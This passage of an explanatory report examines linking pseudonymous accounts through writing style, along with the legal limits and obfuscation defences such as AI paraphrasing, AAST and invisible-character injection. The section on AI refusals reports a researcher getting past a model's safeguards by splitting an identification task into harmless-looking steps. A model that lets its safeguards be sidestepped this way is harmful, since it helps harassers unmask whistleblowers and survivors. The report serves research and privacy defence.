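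Some signals add much more than posting times. When Khan and colleagues also gave their network the name of the community where each comment appeared, the share of matches in the top eight rose from 59.1% to 76.2%. They describe the community as a stand-in for topic, so the gain may be smaller for someone who keeps a separate account for each interest.

In 2013 Goga, Sommer, Teixeira and others linked accounts across Yelp, Flickr and Twitter using the locations attached to posts, the times of the posts and their writing style. Location was the strongest of these signals, but people can remove it by hiding where they post from. Together, the three signals matched Flickr users to their Twitter accounts about as accurately as existing methods that compared usernames.

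Neither of these cross-platform experiments included typing rhythm or play patterns. Yuen and colleagues' work on Dota 2, described in the previous section, shows that combining items, match statistics and mouse movements helps within one game, but all those measurements came from the same matches. These studies therefore don't show how much typing rhythm or play patterns would add to writing style when the two accounts are on different sites, or how much the signals would overlap.

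## Who links accounts, what false matches cost, and what rules apply

Outside research, people who link accounts rarely rely on a similarity score alone. They usually start with a suspicion, look for habits that fit it, and then decide based on other evidence, such as a network log or a confession. The harm from a mistake depends on who makes it. A moderator may suspend an innocent member, and a harasser may go to the wrong person's home.

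### Moderators looking for sockpuppets

A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that a person runs to deceive others. Raszewski and de Kock (2025) explain in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* that people use sockpuppets on Wikipedia to stack votes and create false majorities. "Straw man" sockpuppets argue the opposing side's case badly to discredit it. Others are run for profit. In 2015, volunteer editors uncovered 381 accounts in a ring that extorted money from companies whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected.

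Editors who suspect someone of using sockpuppet accounts present their case to an administrator, who may add evidence from technical logs. Only trusted volunteers called CheckUsers can see an account's network address and browser details. Evidence from writing style is often weak because most suspected sockpuppets leave only short texts, and standard methods assume that authors are not trying to evade detection.

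*Privacy on Wikipedia in the cyberpunk future* (Ladsgroup, 2022), by a volunteer who builds tools for CheckUsers, describes a program that compares the language of two accounts. It draws graphs for a CheckUser to judge, and only CheckUsers on the wikis that use it have access. Ladsgroup argues that such tools could reduce the need to look at network addresses, which can reveal where someone lives or works. Whether they do depends on each wiki's rules, since a match in style could also become the reason for looking up an address. A wiki could forbid blocks based on such tools, but it couldn't stop outsiders from running the same analysis, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text for any purpose.

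In *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, tried grouping Wikipedia edits by meaning. One group contained nine editors and four sockpuppets. All the sockpuppets' edits updated a table on the page about relations between Russia and Ukraine, including the size of each army. ISD suggests using such groups to choose accounts to examine more closely. That limit is sensible because banning a whole group could punish ordinary editors for their interest in a subject.

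### The greeting of a hidden site's administrator

In 2014, police arrested the Australian administrator of a hidden website used to share images of child abuse. The New Daily's *Global paedophile network ‘dark net’ shut down* (2015) describes an unusual greeting, "hiyas", as key to the case. According to the CDPP, Australia's federal prosecution service, the man used similar language on many other forums, under usernames that closely resembled the administrator's.

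A rare greeting can narrow a search more than hundreds of ordinary words, because few people use it. But friends copy one another's greetings, so the similar usernames were important too. These clues helped detectives find a suspect, but they could not prove the crimes. The court sentenced the man to 35 years for abusing at least seven children in his care and for transmitting abuse images. He had used the site to post images of abuse he had committed. After the arrest, detectives ran the site for six months and passed information to police in other countries.

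### Two investigations by journalists

In 2013 the *Sunday Times* received an anonymous tip that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. A reporter asked Patrick Juola, who develops software for identifying authors, to compare the writing. Juola divided the novel into 11 sections and compared each with one novel each by Rowling and the crime writers Val McDermid, P.D. James and Ruth Rendell (Juola 2013, *Rowling and "Galbraith"*). The table shows how many sections were closest to each writer.

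| Measurement | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The test of four-character runs favoured the wrong author, although Juola considers this kind of test very accurate. Rowling came first or second in all four tests. Juola roughly estimates that a randomly chosen author would do so about one time in 16 if the tests were independent.

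At that rate, about 60 in every 1,000 novelists would pass, which is far too many for a search of all novelists. The comparison was useful because the tip had already supplied a name. Juola says that the analysis alone proved nothing, but he explained in Scientific American that a completely different style could have ruled Rowling out and discredited the tip. The newspaper took its evidence to Rowling's agent, and Rowling confirmed the story within a day.

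Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* describes a 2026 attempt by a *New York Times* reporter to identify Bitcoin's creator, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Computerised stylometry gave unsatisfactory results, so the reporter examined vocabulary, hyphenation mistakes and British spellings by hand. These, together with coincidences in the two men's lives, pointed to a British computer scientist, who denies being Nakamoto.

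Anyone who picks features by hand with a suspect in mind can easily notice the similarities and overlook the differences. The similarities may also be common ones, such as British spellings, which millions of people use. Nobody can calculate how often this kind of comparison would single out an innocent person.

### Banks, employers and harassers

Some banks' fraud teams compare a customer's typing and pointer movements with recordings of earlier sessions to catch thieves using stolen passwords. This is verification, and a bank can respond to a mismatch by asking for further proof of identity, so a single error does little harm.

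An employer's search would be more dangerous for the person concerned. Wyss and Overdorf say that anonymous complaints about companies are common on Reddit, and that a company could use stylometry to find out which employee wrote one. They describe this as a risk and don't cite a case. An employer has a short list of candidates and plenty of e-mail from each, so its search would be much easier than searching a forum. If a customer or former employee wrote the complaint, any match to someone on the list would be false.

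Harassers can act on evidence that no moderator or court would accept. A reader of Ladsgroup's article says a news site exposed and harassed a respected Wikipedia editor over an article on the 2020 Delhi riots. The case illustrates the harm of exposure, but the reader doesn't say how the site identified the editor, so it isn't evidence of any method's accuracy.

### Protection against exposure

The argument for linking accounts to protect users is that bans have little effect if moderators can't recognise people who return. Extortion rings, repeated harassment and attempts to fake majority support all depend on opening new accounts. Moderators can also act on a link without learning anyone's legal name.

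The same methods can also expose people who need to stay hidden. Desai and colleagues mention whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse, as well as peer reviewers, who could face retaliation from researchers whose papers they rejected. Lermen and colleagues add that governments could track dissidents and journalists, companies could connect forum posts to customer profiles, and criminals could write more convincing scams. People who fear exposure may also stop posting.

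A survivor of abuse may need moderators to recognise the abuser's new account, and may also need to keep their own account hidden from the abuser. More accurate matching can't resolve this conflict, because it helps both the moderators and the abuser. Who may run a comparison and what they may do with the result therefore matter a great deal.

A false match does more lasting harm when someone publishes a name than when a forum suspends an account, because the forum can restore the account but nobody can take back the name. A false match can also expose an innocent person to harassment or retaliation meant for someone else.

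### How a person's background affects errors

Wyss and Overdorf ran three experiments to test whether authorship errors fall unequally on different groups. The last produced the finding, described earlier, that wrong candidates tend to share the true author's background.

The researchers collected Reddit users who had stated their native language, gender or birth year in a label beside their username. The language group had 161 native English speakers and 250 others, and the gender group had 6,982 people. For age, they compared people born between 1968 and 1972 with people born between 1999 and 2003.

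The first experiment varied the mix of two groups, for example from all women to all men, among four, eight or sixteen candidates. It used ten different sets of people for each mix, and the mix had almost no effect on accuracy. The second experiment compared how often the program misattributed each group's comments. The differences were not statistically significant, which gives no sign that one group was easier to identify than another but does not prove that the rates are equal.

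The third experiment removed the true author from the candidates. The program then assigned comments by both women and men more often to candidates of the author's own gender. It also tended to choose candidates from the author's age group when there were eight or sixteen candidates, but the pattern was less consistent with four. Comments by non-native speakers tended to be assigned to other non-native speakers, especially when the non-native candidates all had the same native language.

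The first two experiments did not reveal this problem because they were closed-set tests, in which the true author is always among the candidates. Most errors in such tests involve comments in which the author departs from their usual style. If the author is absent, the program also has to assign their typical comments to someone else, often a person who learned to write in similar circumstances.

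Suppose moderators ban a Portuguese speaker from an English-language forum and search for a new account by the same person. If the person has not returned, any match is false, and the matched account is more likely than a randomly chosen one to belong to another Portuguese speaker. A test showing equal accuracy across groups would not have revealed this risk.

The study covered only English comments by people who had written at least 6,280 words, and most of the non-native speakers reported a high level of English. The results could differ for less fluent writers. Wyss and Overdorf also studied one trait at a time, so they could not tell how gender, age and language combine.

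### What forensic linguists and courts require

A shared habit is strong evidence only if it is rare among the people who could have written the text. Some speakers of Indian English write "I have a doubt" to mean "I have a question". Suppose 2% of a forum's members do this, and the author of a disputed post always does. The habit then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.02 = 50 across the whole forum. But if all the plausible authors are Indian engineers, and half of them use the phrase, the ratio is only 2.

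A program that measures rarity across the whole internet will also treat the vocabulary of a topic and the slang of a community as personal habits.

Forensic linguists therefore need comparison texts by people with a background similar to the suspect's, as well as the suspect's own undisputed writing of the same kind as the disputed text. Juola asked for both before accepting the Rowling case, and praised the newspaper for choosing writers of similar gender, dialect, genre and period. One reader objected that all four writers were women, so the comparison could not show whether a male writer would have matched better.

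Agreement between several tests is less convincing when they all use the same text. In a scholarly paper, Juola describes another researcher's use of the same software on short stories that might be by Edgar Allan Poe or his brother Henry. All fifteen analyses attributed the stories to Edgar, out of eight candidates, but an unusual feature of the stories could have influenced all of them.

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges may ask whether researchers have tested and reviewed a method, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether experts generally accept it. The error rate is especially hard to establish for account linking. A rate measured on long essays is a poor guide to the rate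 for six forum posts. A closed-set test, in which the real author is always among the candidates, can't measure how often a method would produce a false match when the real author is not a suspect.

A court can also admit only part of an expert's evidence. In 2000, a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI agent describe similarities between threatening letters and a defendant's known writing, but did not let the agent say who had written the letters. Evidence about language has still played a part in serious cases, including a murder conviction, mentioned in Smithsonian Magazine, in which investigators connected a man to messages painted at the crime scene.

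In its 2015 guidelines, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommends that experts report the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. The court combines this ratio with the other evidence and decides who wrote the text. Forum moderators do not have to meet any of these standards before banning someone.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about any person who can be identified, even if only by singling them out. Whether a person counts as identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, including the cost and time required. Pseudonymous posts therefore fall more clearly under the law when an AI agent can identify their author for a few dollars than when an investigator would need hours. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that pseudonymised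 data can be personal data for one holder but not for another who can't realistically identify the person.

The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that is produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Typing rhythm and body movement can meet this definition. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists keystrokes among the features used for biometric identification. Writing style is less certain, because it is a behaviour but the law does not mention it. A company could also argue that a typing profile that fits hundreds of people does not identify anyone uniquely.

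The classification matters because the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. Information about health, political opinions and sexual orientation has the same protection, however it is obtained. For example, linking heron_41's posts about illness to quietmill's real name would create health data about a named person. The law makes an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but someone who wrote about an illness under a pseudonym has not clearly made it public under their own name.

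Using ordinary personal data also requires a legal basis. A platform that looks for sockpuppets could rely on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse, if it weighs that interest against its members' rights and tells them about the processing. EU countries make exemptions for journalism, and police follow a separate EU directive. Purely personal activities fall outside the GDPR, but a harasser who publishes a name for anyone to read can't rely on that exception.

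### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act is among the strictest US laws of its kind because individuals can sue under it. A company must give written notice and get a written release before collecting someone's biometric identifiers. It may owe $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

The law's definition is much narrower than the European one. It lists fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It does not list typing rhythm, pointer movements or recordings of how someone moves in virtual reality, though a headset that scans the shape of a user's face or hands could still fall under the law. The law expressly excludes writing samples, so it does not cover stylometry on forum posts.

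The law also exempts government agencies and financial institutions that are subject to federal privacy rules, so adding typing rhythm to the list would still leave out many banks' fraud teams. California's consumer privacy law defines biometric information more broadly, including keystroke and gait patterns, but gives people far less power to sue over how companies collect them.

### Limits on bulk access

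Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how quickly anyone can request user data, detect automated copying (scraping) and restrict bulk downloads. These measures would mainly hinder large searches. The Hacker News experiment, for example, needed posts from about 89,000 accounts, which would take much longer to collect under a strict limit. But someone investigating one account may need only a few pages, and a slow program can look much like an ordinary reader.

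Limits on data access are also less effective when copies exist elsewhere. Reddit's programming interface returns only the 1,000 most recent threads in a community. Wyss and Overdorf collected up to 21.7 times as many threads by also using a public web archive as they could through the interface alone. Wikipedia, Lichess and Hacker News already allow bulk downloads, so new restrictions would not affect the copies people have made.

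Lermen and colleagues did not measure how much any of these limits would reduce successful matches. The limits would also hinder researchers who study manipulation and moderators who look for sockpuppets, since both rely on the same access. Platforms that leave data too open can face penalties in Europe. In 2022, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €265 million after people scraped users' details through Facebook's search and contact tools.

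### Refusals by AI models

AI companies can train their models to refuse to identify authors, but the same model may answer more often in one product than in another. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the 1,258 Reddit comments described earlier. The model gave no answer for 323 (26%) through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and for 14 (1%) through the programming interface. The researchers see this as evidence that companies could make refusals more common. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing.

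A follow-up test compared the two routes on 500 of the comments, chosen to include many by users whom the model knew well.

| Result | Claude Code | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right user | 145 | 181 |
| Named a wrong user | 146 | 299 |
| Refused | 199 | 16 |
| Other response | 10 | 4 |

Through Claude Code, the model named about half as many wrong users as through the programming interface, but only 20% fewer right ones. Of the 199 refusals, 185 mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person and 42 mentioned privacy. In this test, refusals therefore did more to prevent false accusations than to protect the people the model could recognise. The wording of the request also had a large effect. With a different wording, the model named the right user 22 times through Claude Code and 157 times through the programming interface.

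Refusals also depend on the model recognising what the user wants. That is hard if, as Lermen and colleagues argue, each step of linking looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. A recruiter or a market researcher might ask for the same things. In the study of Anthropic's interviews described earlier, Li got past a model's safeguards by dividing the work into such steps. A model that refused all of them would be much less useful to people who aren't trying to identify anyone.

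A company can look for patterns across many requests, such as thousands of profile summaries followed by comparisons between them. This might reveal a large operation, but it requires monitoring customers' activity and does not work for models that people run on their own computers. It is also poorly suited to catching a stalker, who may need only a few requests to find one person.

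## Changing how a text is written, by hand or by machine

Someone who wants to keep two accounts from being linked can try to write differently on each, either by changing their own habits or by having a program rewrite every post. Both are forms of authorship obfuscation, which means changing a text to make its author harder to identify while keeping its meaning. The facts and opinions in the text therefore remain, and these can also identify the author.

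### Disguise and imitation by hand

The classic experiments predate large language models. In 2009, Brennan and Greenstadt had 15 people try to fool three stylometric methods. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt reported a larger version in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), with 57 writers and four methods. These ranged from a neural network using nine simple measurements to a version of Writeprints, the feature set described earlier.

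Each participant supplied several thousand words of existing formal writing and then wrote two passages of about 500 words. In one, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style. In the other, they described their day in the style of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*.

The four methods were highly accurate on the participants' ordinary writing but did about as well as random guessing on the disguised passages. They attributed up to 67% of the imitations to McCarthy, depending on the method, compared with 68 to 91% in the 2009 experiment. The participants were not professional writers, knew nothing about stylometry and spent little time on the task.

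Disguise probably explains only part of the drop in accuracy. In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022), Wang, Juola and Riddell obtained similar results but concluded that the original study had overstated how well the defences work. Its participants had switched from formal documents to a description of a neighbourhood, and a change of genre lowers accuracy even when nobody is disguising their style. The study had no control group writing the same descriptions in their normal style, so it could not separate the effect of disguise from the effect of genre.

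### Why a disguise is hard to keep up

Participants in these experiments had to disguise their style for 500 words, but the owner of heron_41 would have to do it for years, including when tired or angry. Giving up a favourite greeting is easy, but controlling how often one writes "of" or chooses "since" over "because" is much harder. An observer can also ignore the disguised posts if a few from before the owner became careful are still online.

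Disguising a writing style can leave detectable traces. In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt trained a program to separate disguised and imitative passages from ordinary writing, with an F1 score of 96.6%. People who hide their style tend to use simpler words and shorter sentences. The program may do worse on real posts, because the disguised passages were all about a few set subjects and the ordinary writing was not. It also detects only possible disguise and doesn't identify the writer.

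The same study examined a hoax blog that an American man had written while posing as a woman in Syria. The signs that revealed disguise in short passages were of little use here, because the writer had grown used to the role. Ordinary authorship comparison was more helpful, since even a practised hoaxer finds it hard to keep up a different style for long.

### Anonymouth

*Use Fewer Instances of the Letter "i"* (McDonald, Afroz and colleagues, 2012) introduced Anonymouth, a program meant to help people disguise their writing more systematically. The user gave it a draft, other samples of their own writing and samples by other people. Anonymouth identified which measurements set the draft apart, chose target values closer to other people's, and suggested changes. The user then edited the draft and ran the comparison again.

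In a small trial, 80% of participants anonymized their document against the program's fixed set of authors and limited set of measurements, but the protection failed against a larger set of measurements. Participants also found it difficult to revise a finished text. The paper's title shows why, since few people can use the letter "i" less often without rewriting whole sentences.

Anonymouth's weakness affects every tool that adjusts a text until one particular program fails to identify the author. The user doesn't know which program an observer will run, and the observer can choose one years later.

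### How machines rewrite a text

Round-trip translation sends a text through one or more other languages and back. The translator substitutes common wording at each step, which removes misspellings, slang and some punctuation habits. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt found it ineffective in 2012, but the 2022 replication found that it seemed to reduce attribution accuracy and deserved another look. Translators had improved greatly between the studies, so the two results need not conflict. Translating through more languages removes more of the original wording but also causes more errors.

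Word substitution replaces individual words with near-synonyms. Mutant-X, a 2019 system by Mahmood and colleagues, makes many such replacements and keeps the versions that a chosen attribution program is least able to recognise. It leaves most of the sentence structure unchanged and, like Anonymouth, depends on the program the user tests against.

Style-controlled rewriting changes selected features of a text. StyleRemix, a 2024 system by Fisher and colleagues, has separate adjustments for features such as length and formality, and applies the ones that would move the text furthest from its author's habits. If an author usually writes long, formal sentences, the system would make them shorter and more casual.

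A large language model can do all of this at once if someone tells it to paraphrase a text and hide the author's style. It can also write as somebody else. In *Occluded Oculus*, Dilworth (2026) had a small model invent a random person and rewrite a text in that person's voice, but the model most often began with a Brazilian and relied on national stereotypes. An account that sounded like a different caricature in every post would attract attention.

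### One sentence before and after

Suppose heron_41 writes the following on the health forum:

> Honestly i gave up the joinery last spring cos me hands wouldnt close round a chisel - and the dog cant hear the doorbell now, so we're a right pair !!

A language model might turn it into this:

> I stopped working as a joiner last spring because I could no longer grip a chisel. My dog has lost its hearing.

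| Clue | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Opening habit | "Honestly" | Gone |
| Capitals | Lower-case "i" | Gone |
| Apostrophes | Missing from "wouldnt" and "cant" | Gone |
| Punctuation | Hyphen as a dash, space before "!!" | Gone |
| Regional speech | "cos me hands", "a right pair" | Gone |
| Trade | Joinery | Remains |
| Time of the change | Last spring | Remains |
| Health problem | Weak grip | Remains |
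| Pet | Deaf dog | Remains |
| Joke | Owner and dog compared | Remains, but flatter |

A program that counts spelling and punctuation would have little left to compare. But a language model would summarise both versions almost identically, and could match either one to quietmill's posts about staircases and a deaf spaniel.

Word substitution alone would remove fewer of the style clues. It might change "gave up" to "quit" but leave the lower-case "i" and the spacing. To remove the facts, the writer would have to say something like "I had to leave a manual job because of my health", which is safer but less useful to another patient who wants to know how the illness affects grip.

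### Rewriting against models that name authors

Desai and colleagues, whose models named authors from a single text, also tested whether paraphrasing helps hide the author. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the author's style less identifiable but keep the content. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the author of each version. The table shows how often they succeeded, with the two rewrites averaged.

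| Collection | Opus 5.5, original | Opus 5.5, rewritten | Argon, original | Argon, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished reviews by six people | 41.2% | 15.6% | 40.7% | 14.9% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 10.0% | 6.9% |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 18.6% | 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 31.7% | 25.0% |

(The public-review figures start higher than those given earlier because they cover only about 700 of the 1,559 reviews, those with usable answers for all three versions.)

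Rewriting prevented about four in ten of Opus 5.5's correct identifications on Reddit, about six in ten for the unpublished reviews, and only one in ten for papers. A likely reason is that a paper's subject matter reveals more about who wrote it. A rewritten paper still describes the same experiment, and few people work on it. The large drop for the unpublished reviews is less certain than it looks, because six people wrote all 398 of them and the habits of a few could dominate the result.

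Paraphrasing did little to hide the writers Opus 5.5 had rated as very familiar. The model correctly named the author for 32 of the 34 stories by these writers before paraphrasing, and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. Such writers reuse themes and plots as well as phrases, and a paraphrase keeps the plot.

The experiment probably understates the remaining risk, because Desai and colleagues did not test the rewrites on Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in their main test. If Fable 5.2's accuracy on Reddit fell in the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, it would still identify who wrote about 19% of the rewritten comments, more than Opus 5.5 did with the originals. The experiment also left out the study's largest collection, 15,136 conference reviews from 2020, so the effect of paraphrasing on those reviews is unknown.

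### Texts that AI appears to have written

Another result from the same study seems far more encouraging for people who want to hide. The detector Pangram had labelled each public review and paper as human, mixed or AI-written, and accuracy fell steeply from human to mixed text and again from mixed to AI-written text.

| Texts | Pangram's label | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
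| Public reviews | Human | 571 | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| Public reviews | Mixed | 218 | 23.8% | 17.9% |
| Public reviews | AI | 770 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Research papers | Human | 34 | 84.8% | 72.7% |
| Research papers | Mixed | 56 | 41.1% | 25.5% |
| Research papers | AI | 30 | 13.3% | 10.0% |

The low accuracy on AI-labelled reviews may be partly due to the prompt, which told the models to name a human author. A model that recognised a text as machine-written might have answered that no person wrote it, or guessed. In a follow-up on 500 public reviews, about half of Fable 5.2's replies that named nobody mentioned that AI had written the review or helped with it. A prompt that mentioned AI involvement and asked who had probably submitted the review might have produced more correct names. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that running a review through a language model makes its author almost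 completely safe from identification.

The rows also compare different people. Reviewers who leave the writing to AI may be less prominent or may include less personal detail in a review. The paraphrasing test avoids this problem by comparing each text with its own rewrite, and the effect was much smaller there. Among public reviews that Pangram had not labelled as AI, rewriting lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy from 35.8% to about 25%.

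Much of the gap between 25% and 2% may come from who supplied the ideas. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say. A paraphrased review still contains the reviewer's objections. If a model reads the paper and writes the whole review, the model also supplies the objections, and little remains that could identify the reviewer. This may protect the reviewer well, but it does so by leaving out their opinion.

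### Protecting a whole account

All these figures are for single texts, but most accounts contain many. A rewrite can hide a habit well enough that no single post identifies the author, and still leave a small difference that is detectable across the whole account. As a rule of thumb, if a rewriting tool halves the difference in how often two people use a word, an observer needs about four times as much text to detect the remaining difference, and a long-established account may well contain that much.

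Ma and colleagues measured this with 250 Reddit users who had written about financial hardship. They took two groups of posts from each user and rewrote both. They then used LUAR, the author embedding described earlier, to search for a user's second group among all 250, given the first. The table shows how often the right user was among the top eight matches, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance.

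| Treatment | 1 post per group | 8 posts | 16 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 100% | 100% |
| RUPTA | 40.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| KiP | 17.6% | 86.4% | 97.8% |
| JAMDEC | 8.4% | 41.6% | 74.8% |
| AAST | 3.6% | 31.8% | 60.7% |

RUPTA uses a language model to remove identifying information. KiP is a model trained to hide style while keeping the text readable. JAMDEC uses small models to generate many versions of a post around its keywords, then filters the results. All three treat each post separately. KiP looks quite effective when the observer has one post, but gives almost no protection with 16 posts.

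AAST, or Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation, is Ma and colleagues' own method. It chooses rewrites for a group of posts together:

1. One language model condenses each post into its main points, and another writes four new versions from them.
2. The program discards the half of the versions whose style is closest to the original post.
3. It considers the posts one at a time and gives each remaining version a score, based on how the whole group of posts would look with that version in it.

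The score for a version c is

L(c) = 0.6 × s_partner(c) − 0.4 × s_crowd(c)

where s_partner is the group's similarity to the same user's other group, and s_crowd is its average similarity to the eight most similar groups by other people. A lower score is better. Suppose one version gives similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, and another gives 0.65 and 0.55. Their scores are 0.24 and 0.17, so the program prefers the second, which separates the user's two groups while staying close to the crowd. When several versions score almost equally well, it picks the one that shares the fewest character sequences with the other group.

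AAST reduced the success rate for single posts to about chance. But with 16 posts, the right user was still in the top eight 61% of the time, or 64% when a different language model did the rewriting. The method only delays identification until an account has more posts.

Choosing versions for the group as a whole provides only part of the benefit. When the researchers dropped only this step, the figure rose from 61% to 75%, still far below the 100% for unaltered posts. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from rewriting from condensed main points.

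The comparison favours AAST in one respect, because its program measures similarity with LUAR, which was also the main attacker. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a program that counts character and word sequences. With 16 posts, that program put the right user in the top eight 79% of the time without protection, 64% with KiP, 40% with JAMDEC and 22% with AAST. AAST's advantage was not limited to LUAR. However, the researchers did not test it against an observer who knows about AAST and adapts to it, which they leave for future work.

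The main test also assumes that both groups of posts have been rewritten, but the owner of heron_41 may have years of unaltered posts as quietmill. A second experiment, with 500 journalists who had published both news articles and tweets, comes closer to this situation. AAST rewrote one kind of text, and the attacker compared it with unaltered text of the other kind. The right journalist was among the attacker's top eight candidates 5 to 8% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. The rate was somewhat higher with the two other rewriting methods tested. The results don't include a rate for unaltered texts, so it is unknown how much rewriting reduced the attacker's success.

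AAST is also hard to use on a live account because it works on a finished collection, where it can revise every choice until the group looks right. People post one message at a time, and others will already have read and copied the earlier ones. Ma and colleagues also warn that moving a text's style closer to the crowd's may lead an observer to match it to an innocent person who writes similarly, especially in a small community.

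### Hidden characters

TraceTarnish, a set of programs by the computer scientist Robert Dilworth, combines translation and paraphrase with the insertion of characters that take up no space on the screen. Dilworth (2025) proposed inserting these characters in *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution*. If one is placed after the "b" in "but", a reader still sees the ordinary word, while a program that counts words fails to match it to the "but" on its list.

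Later versions also replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Latin "o" with the Cyrillic one, and change American spellings to British. Dilworth calls the three changes together "injection", and a person reading the post would hardly notice them.

*Occluded Oculus* tested how much each part of TraceTarnish contributes. Dilworth took one essay, made 15 altered versions using every combination of translation, paraphrase, imitation and injection, and had stylometric software choose among three possible authors for each version. Injection was the most effective. The software's comparison texts included the original essay, which should have made the altered versions easier to recognise. Even so, a test with one essay and three candidates is too small to show how often the method would protect other people.

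Dilworth (2026) concluded in *StegoStylo* that hiding characters in 33% of a text's words is enough to conceal its author. This figure comes from a single nine-word sentence. Dilworth added an invisible character to one more word at a time and used a verification program to compare each version with the original sentence.

| Altered words out of nine | Similarity score | Counted as a match |
|---|---|---|
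| None | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 or 2 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 3 (the 33% level) | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0.30 | No |
| 5 | 0.03 | No |
| 6 | 0.01 | No |
| 7 or more | 0.00 | No |

The program counts a score above 0.5 as a match. In the test, it stopped recognising a sentence once enough of the words no longer matched, which was almost inevitable. The test didn't compare the sentence with other people's writing, so it provides little evidence about whether software can recognise an author. The 33% threshold may not hold for a longer text.

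A second test in *StegoStylo* gave only weak evidence that altering a text with TraceTarnish worked. The program rated the true author as the least likely source of the altered text, but it had also rated another man as a likelier source of the unaltered text, with a score of 0.84 to the true author's 0.51.

An observer can largely defeat this defence by deleting the invisible characters and changing the lookalikes back, which recovers the original wording and punctuation apart from a few British spellings. Dilworth accepts that routine cleaning of this kind would neutralise injection, but hopes that most observers won't bother. Lookalike letters take more work to reverse, and Dilworth cites researchers who found no tool that could convert all of them automatically. But a program that reads text from an image could recover the letters from their shapes.

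Some websites remove such characters before publishing a post, so the writer may wrongly believe they are protected. If the site keeps the characters, an observer can clean the text later, including with tools that do not yet exist. Translation and paraphrase are more reliable because they replace the original wording, and an observer can't recover it from the post.

Hidden characters can make linking easier. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings* warns that they may mark a text as manipulated or act as a fingerprint. Suppose one account in 10,000 on a forum posts text with invisible characters in the middle of English words. If heron_41 and quietmill both post such text, that shared habit has a likelihood ratio of up to 10,000, which is far stronger than most evidence from writing style.

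Rewriting can leave subtler signs. *Tuning for TraceTarnish* (Dilworth, 2025) applied the programs to Reddit comments and found that the rates of function words, the mix of content words and the variety of vocabulary were the best indicators of tampering. Spotting these changes seems to require the original text, which an observer would not normally have.

### Lost meaning and lost voice

Rewrites that protect the writer better usually preserve less of the meaning. Ma and colleagues used an automatic test, scored out of 100, of whether a rewrite preserves the original's main point. With 16 Reddit posts per group, RUPTA scored 86 when it used the same language model as in the table above, but it gave no protection. AAST scored 73 and JAMDEC 46. In the experiment with journalists, AAST's rewritten tweets scored only 15 to 18, probably because a short tweet has little content left after a program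 removes the names, links and hashtags.

The rewriting programs sometimes damaged the text. JAMDEC dropped a parent's diagnosis from a post asking for help with that illness. KiP split words into pieces, such as "griev ing". A paraphrasing program in TraceTarnish sometimes replaced a sentence with a repeated telephone number. AAST's text was more fluent, but single posts shrank from an average of 159 words to 107. An automatic check also found a different overall sentiment in about 15% of its Reddit rewrites.

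AAST kept the diagnosis, along with the writer's money problems and loss of faith. These details make the rewrite useful to people who might reply, but they are also clues that a language model would use to match the account by content. That may be why Pham and colleagues' disguised chatbot conversations, described earlier, remained almost as easy to link.

No automatic score measures how much of a writer's voice is lost in a rewrite. Regulars on a forum recognise one another by their jokes and turns of phrase, and people asking for support may want to sound like themselves. A polished rewrite can also make a post look as if a bot wrote it. In a test on texts with human ideas and AI prose, some of them only lightly edited, Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI-written 81% of the time.

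### Giving the draft to a provider

A person who uses a commercial chatbot to disguise a draft leaves the provider with both the original text and the rewrite. The provider may also know the writer's name, payment details or network address. The rewrite may hide the writer from other forum members, but anyone who obtains any records the provider keeps, through a leak or a court order, can use them to link the post to the customer without stylometry.

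Running the model on one's own computer avoids this. Dilworth chose an offline translator and a small local model for that reason, although limited computing power ruled out longer chains of rewriting. AAST also works with models that anyone can download. In one test with blog posts, it produced 8,000 rewrites in 5.8 hours, or one every 2.6 seconds, on three professional graphics cards. An ordinary laptop would be much slower or need a weaker model.

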